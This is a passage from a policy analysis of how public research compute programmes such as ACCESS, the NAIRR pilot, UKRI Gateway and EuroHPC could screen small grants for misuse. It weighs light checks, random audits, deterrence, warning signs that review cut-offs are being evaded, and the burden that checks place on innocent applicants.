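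A programme with only 4,800 hours could still use light checks by making its top tier smaller. Intensively reviewing the largest 61 grants and lightly checking the rest would take about the same time as intensively reviewing only the largest 120. It would cover much more if β is low and slightly less if β is high. Coverage would be 22% instead of 5% at β = 0, 35% instead of 28% at β = 0.5, and 65% instead of 68% at β = 1.

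With more money, a programme could review the top tier, run light checks on all the smaller grants and intensively review the 5% of them that those checks flag. This would take 11,640 hours, about an eighth of the time needed to review everything. With the same trigger, it would cover 54% of the risk at β = 0, 65% at β = 0.5 and 84% at β = 1, even if the light checks stopped nothing by themselves.

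### What random audits can find

A random audit is an intensive review of a grant chosen by lot. Suppose 2 of the 2,280 smaller grants are misused and the programme audits 100. The chance that the audits miss both is

(2,180 × 2,179) / (2,280 × 2,279),

or about 91%. The programme therefore has a 9% chance of finding at least one. If it repeated this every year with two new cases each time, it would wait nearly 12 years on average before finding anything.

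The programme would have to audit about 670 small grants for an even chance of finding at least one of the two misused grants. For a 95% chance, it would have to audit about 1,770, which is more than three quarters of its small grants and would take 70,800 hours. All of these figures assume that an auditor who reads about a misused grant recognises the misuse.

Audits show roughly how common misuse is. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1% requires 300 reviews that find no misuse, which would take three years at 100 audits a year. Even a 1% rate would mean about 23 misused grants a year.

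Audits should probably happen partway through a project, when there is some work to compare with the proposal. ACCESS already requires a progress report before it releases the second half of a project's credits, and an auditor could check that report against the job records. A researcher who had proposed one thing and run another would have to explain the difference before getting the remaining credits. But a harmful project that needed only the first half of its credits would already be finished.

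### What deterrence can add

Random audits could prevent more misuse than they find if people know about them in advance. With 100 audits among 2,280 grants, someone misusing a grant has a 4.4% chance of being audited. If auditors recognise half of the misuse they see, the chance of being caught is about 2.2%. Someone who weighs the expected loss against the gain will hold back if the loss from being caught is more than about 45 times the gain from the misuse.

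The prospect of an audit may be enough to deter a researcher with a career to protect. The bitcoin miner whom NSF barred from its machines had made $8,000 to $10,000. By this reckoning, a possible loss of about $360,000 to $450,000 should have deterred him, and a research career is probably worth more than that. Someone who needs the machine only once, for a serious attack, has much less to lose from a ban. A criminal penalty might still deter such a person, but only if investigators could trace the harm back to the grant.

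At β = 0, the audits in the table would match the coverage of light checks if they deterred about one misuser in six, but they would still take 1,720 more hours. No compute programme seems to have tested whether announcing audits deters misuse. A programme could get some evidence by announcing audits to a random half of new projects and comparing how often people in each half share accounts or run work outside their proposals.

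### What programmes ask of small requests now

Most programmes already look briefly at small requests, mainly to see whether the applicant is eligible and the work suits the machine. In its first year, ACCESS approved over 93% of requests, and a typical project first used a machine less than two weeks after its request.

The NAIRR pilot, the trial version of a US national AI resource, has a similar route. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) describes start-up projects of up to three months on a single machine, for which applicants fill in an online form and can add one page. Research requests can be up to three pages long and go to at least two reviewers. They must name every team member, including students, and the models, software and datasets the project needs. Those details would support a trigger based on subject or user, but none of the review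 criteria concerns misuse. NSF is now setting up an operations centre to run the national portal for the full resource. That portal would be a convenient place to add the missing questions.

In the UK, small requests for AI computing go through the Gateway route, run by UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder. According to UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, one member of staff gives each application a light-touch review, asking whether the use of AI is novel, what the project will produce and how it supports government priorities. UKRI then sorts applications into three tiers and, when machine time is short, chooses partly by lottery within the upper two. In the top tier, it gives priority to people who haven't used the machines before.

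The UKRI (2025) guidance included a question closer to misuse, namely whether anyone had raised concerns about a project's compliance information. Applicants must still supply that information, but the published criteria no longer include the question. Staff may still act on a problem they notice.

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, which provides supercomputers across Europe, is the quickest to decide. Its Playground route, for companies new to the machines, is first come, first served. EuroHPC JU's *Playground Access to AI factories* (2025) promises a decision within two working days, after checks on eligibility and technical fit. EuroHPC JU's *Fast Lane Access to AI factories* describes a medium-sized route that takes four working days. According to EuroHPC JU's *Access to the EuroHPCJU supercomputers* (2025), AI experts evaluate only requests on the larger routes.

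| Route | Size of grant | Basis of the decision | Time to a decision or to access |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACCESS Explore | Up to 400,000 credits | Eligibility and fit with the machine | Usually within two weeks |
| NAIRR pilot start-up | One machine, up to three months | Form and optional page | Within two weeks |
| UKRI Gateway | Up to 10,000 GPU-hours | One reviewer, then partly by lot | About a month |
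| EuroHPC Playground | 5,000 GPU-hours | Eligibility and technical fit | Two working days |
| EuroHPC Fast Lane | 10,000 to 50,000 GPU-hours | Technical feasibility | Four working days |

A light check of one hour would fit any of these schedules. A 40-hour review takes one person five working days, which is too long for either EuroHPC route. A programme that wants to review flagged requests therefore needs a way to take them out of the fast queue, or to release a small part of the compute time during the review.

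EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Factories* says users must also submit a report once an allocation ends. The report could help an investigator reconstruct what happened, but it comes too late to prevent misuse during the allocation.

### Signs that a cut-off is failing

Each way a cut-off can fail leaves some sign in a programme's own records, though most of the signs also have innocent causes.

| What goes wrong | Sign | Possible innocent cause |
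|---|---|---|
| Applicants shrink requests to avoid review | Awards bunch just under the cut-off | Round numbers, or a quicker decision below it |
| A group splits its work | Several awards to the same people | Separate research grants |
| A project outgrows its award | Use far above the award | Free or low-priority time |
| The cut-off falls out of date | Worrying models appear that took less compute than the cut-off | None |
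| Reviewers pass everything | No questions, conditions or refusals | Nothing was wrong |

A programme can check for bunching by counting the awards within 10% of the cut-off on either side. With 2,400 grants and a cut-off at the top 5%, the log-normal predicts about 13 just below and 11 just above. Thirty below and three above would be hard to explain by chance. To help rule out clustering at round numbers as the cause, the programme can compare the counts with those from before the cut-off existed, and choose a cut-off that is not a round number, such as 47,000 hours.

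Some bunching of grant sizes is inevitable where the rules give applicants a reason to ask for a particular amount. A European company that asks for 50,000 GPU-hours can get them in four working days, while one that asks for more has to go through peer review. On the Playground route, every award is exactly 5,000 hours, so nobody can infer an applicant's intentions from the size.

Splitting is easier in some programmes than in others. UKRI sets no limit on how many Gateway applications one researcher can make, as long as each stands alone. A project that has used over 90% of its time can also ask for a top-up of half its original award. Four awards with top-ups come to 60,000 GPU-hours, more than the 50,000 minimum for UKRI's large-grant competition, the *AI open access call*. But the lottery and the priority for first-time users make it risky to count on all four.

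There is also a middle route for smaller companies, with a limit of 20,000 GPU-hours according to Isambard's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI*. Adding up a company's awards therefore means counting all of its awards from every route.

In the United States, ACCESS lets researchers hold one project for each merit-reviewed grant, while those without funding can have only one research project, so it is mainly well-funded groups that can split their work across projects. ACCESS doesn't let researchers move credits between projects, but they could save a half-trained model under one project and continue training it under another.

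The Digital Research Alliance of Canada lets a researcher lead only one ordinary application at a time, although the same person can join others as a co-investigator. It applies its minimum request size to each machine separately, so it rejects a request for 20 RGU-years split evenly between two machines. This keeps small requests out of the competition, but if a misuse cut-off worked the same way, a group could stay below it by spreading its work over several machines.

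The remedy for splitting is to add up each person's awards and top-ups, including awards where that person is only a co-investigator. The running total of use recommended earlier would catch projects that outgrow their awards, like the one on XSEDE that exceeded its award by more than 2,000%.

An outdated cut-off is harder to notice because nothing in the records changes. When UKRI replaced one of the two Gateway machines, Dawn, with Zenith in October 2026, it kept the limit at 10,000 GPU-hours, though some chips can do far more in an hour than others. Canada avoids this problem by counting in RGUs, which give more weight to more powerful chips. But RGUs don't account for better training methods, which also reduce the compute a dangerous model needs.

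A large biological model is likely to need at least roughly 70,000 H100-hours, so a grant of 50,000 H100-hours falls just short. If the requirement drops threefold a year, that grant will be large enough in about four months, and a 10,000-hour grant in under two years. A programme should therefore compare its cut-off with recent models at least once a year, and lower the cut-off when a worrying capability requires less compute than that.

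Approval rates are a poor measure of whether reviewers are paying attention. If one grant in a thousand is misused, a perfect reviewer will still approve nearly everything. Invented proposals with a hidden problem are a better test. A team that catches the problem in ten out of ten such proposals can be 95% confident that it would catch at least 74% of similar ones. The programme should also check whether reviewers ask questions or attach conditions, since a team that does neither for a year may have stopped reading closely.

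### Who bears the burden

Almost everyone a trigger flags will be innocent. If the light checks flag 114 of the 2,280 smaller grants and only 2 of the 2,280 are misused, at least 112 of the flagged applicants have done nothing wrong. A flag should therefore lead to a conversation rather than a refusal. If each flagged applicant spends ten hours answering questions, the total is 1,140 hours, which the programme's budget does not include.

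Delay matters more for small grants because they are short. Gateway projects have to use their hours within three months, and UKRI doesn't let them defer the start once it has made an award. Two weeks of questions after the award would take up about 15% of such a project's time. Reviewing before the award avoids this, though the applicant still waits longer.

Identity checks are quick for someone at a large university with a matching email address, but ACCESS no longer accepts retired or self-employed researchers who have no eligible organisation. One team member whose email doesn't match also blocks every new request from the project. A large laboratory may have an administrator to sort this out, while a graduate student leading her first project will probably have to do it herself.

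People without research grants already face an extra test at ACCESS, where reviewers assess the intellectual merit of their work because no funder has done so. Small firms in the UK also have more paperwork than universities. Public compute can make up at most 70% of a small company's project costs in a feasibility study, so the company has to find other funding worth at least 43% of the compute. For experimental development the limit is 45%, and the company has to find more than the compute is worth. These funding limits come from subsidy law and have nothing to do with misuse, but any new check will add to the requirements these applicants already face.

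It is hard to measure how many people such requirements put off. ACCESS surveyed more than 1,300 researchers in its first year, and 84% of those who answered were satisfied with the amount of information it asked for. Only 143 answered the question about the outcome of their requests, and the survey would have missed anyone who had given up before applying. ACCESS (2026) reports twice as many projects and PIs as under XSEDE, as one would expect if shorter forms bring in new users. But AI-related activity rose by 900% over the same period, so demand might have grown as much even with the old forms.

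A trigger based on the user can easily work against newcomers. For example, treating a first application as a warning sign would delay the people UKRI deliberately prioritises. Questions about the subject and the planned model are fairer and more directly related to the danger. They will still affect some fields much more than others, especially biology and computer security, where much of the flagged work will be defensive.

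A mistaken refusal does the most harm to applicants who can't afford to rent compute elsewhere, so they need a way to challenge it. At ACCESS, researchers can appeal the review committee's decisions within four weeks, but that committee doesn't judge Explore or Discover requests. A programme that starts refusing small grants because of possible misuse would have to extend the right of appeal to those applicants.
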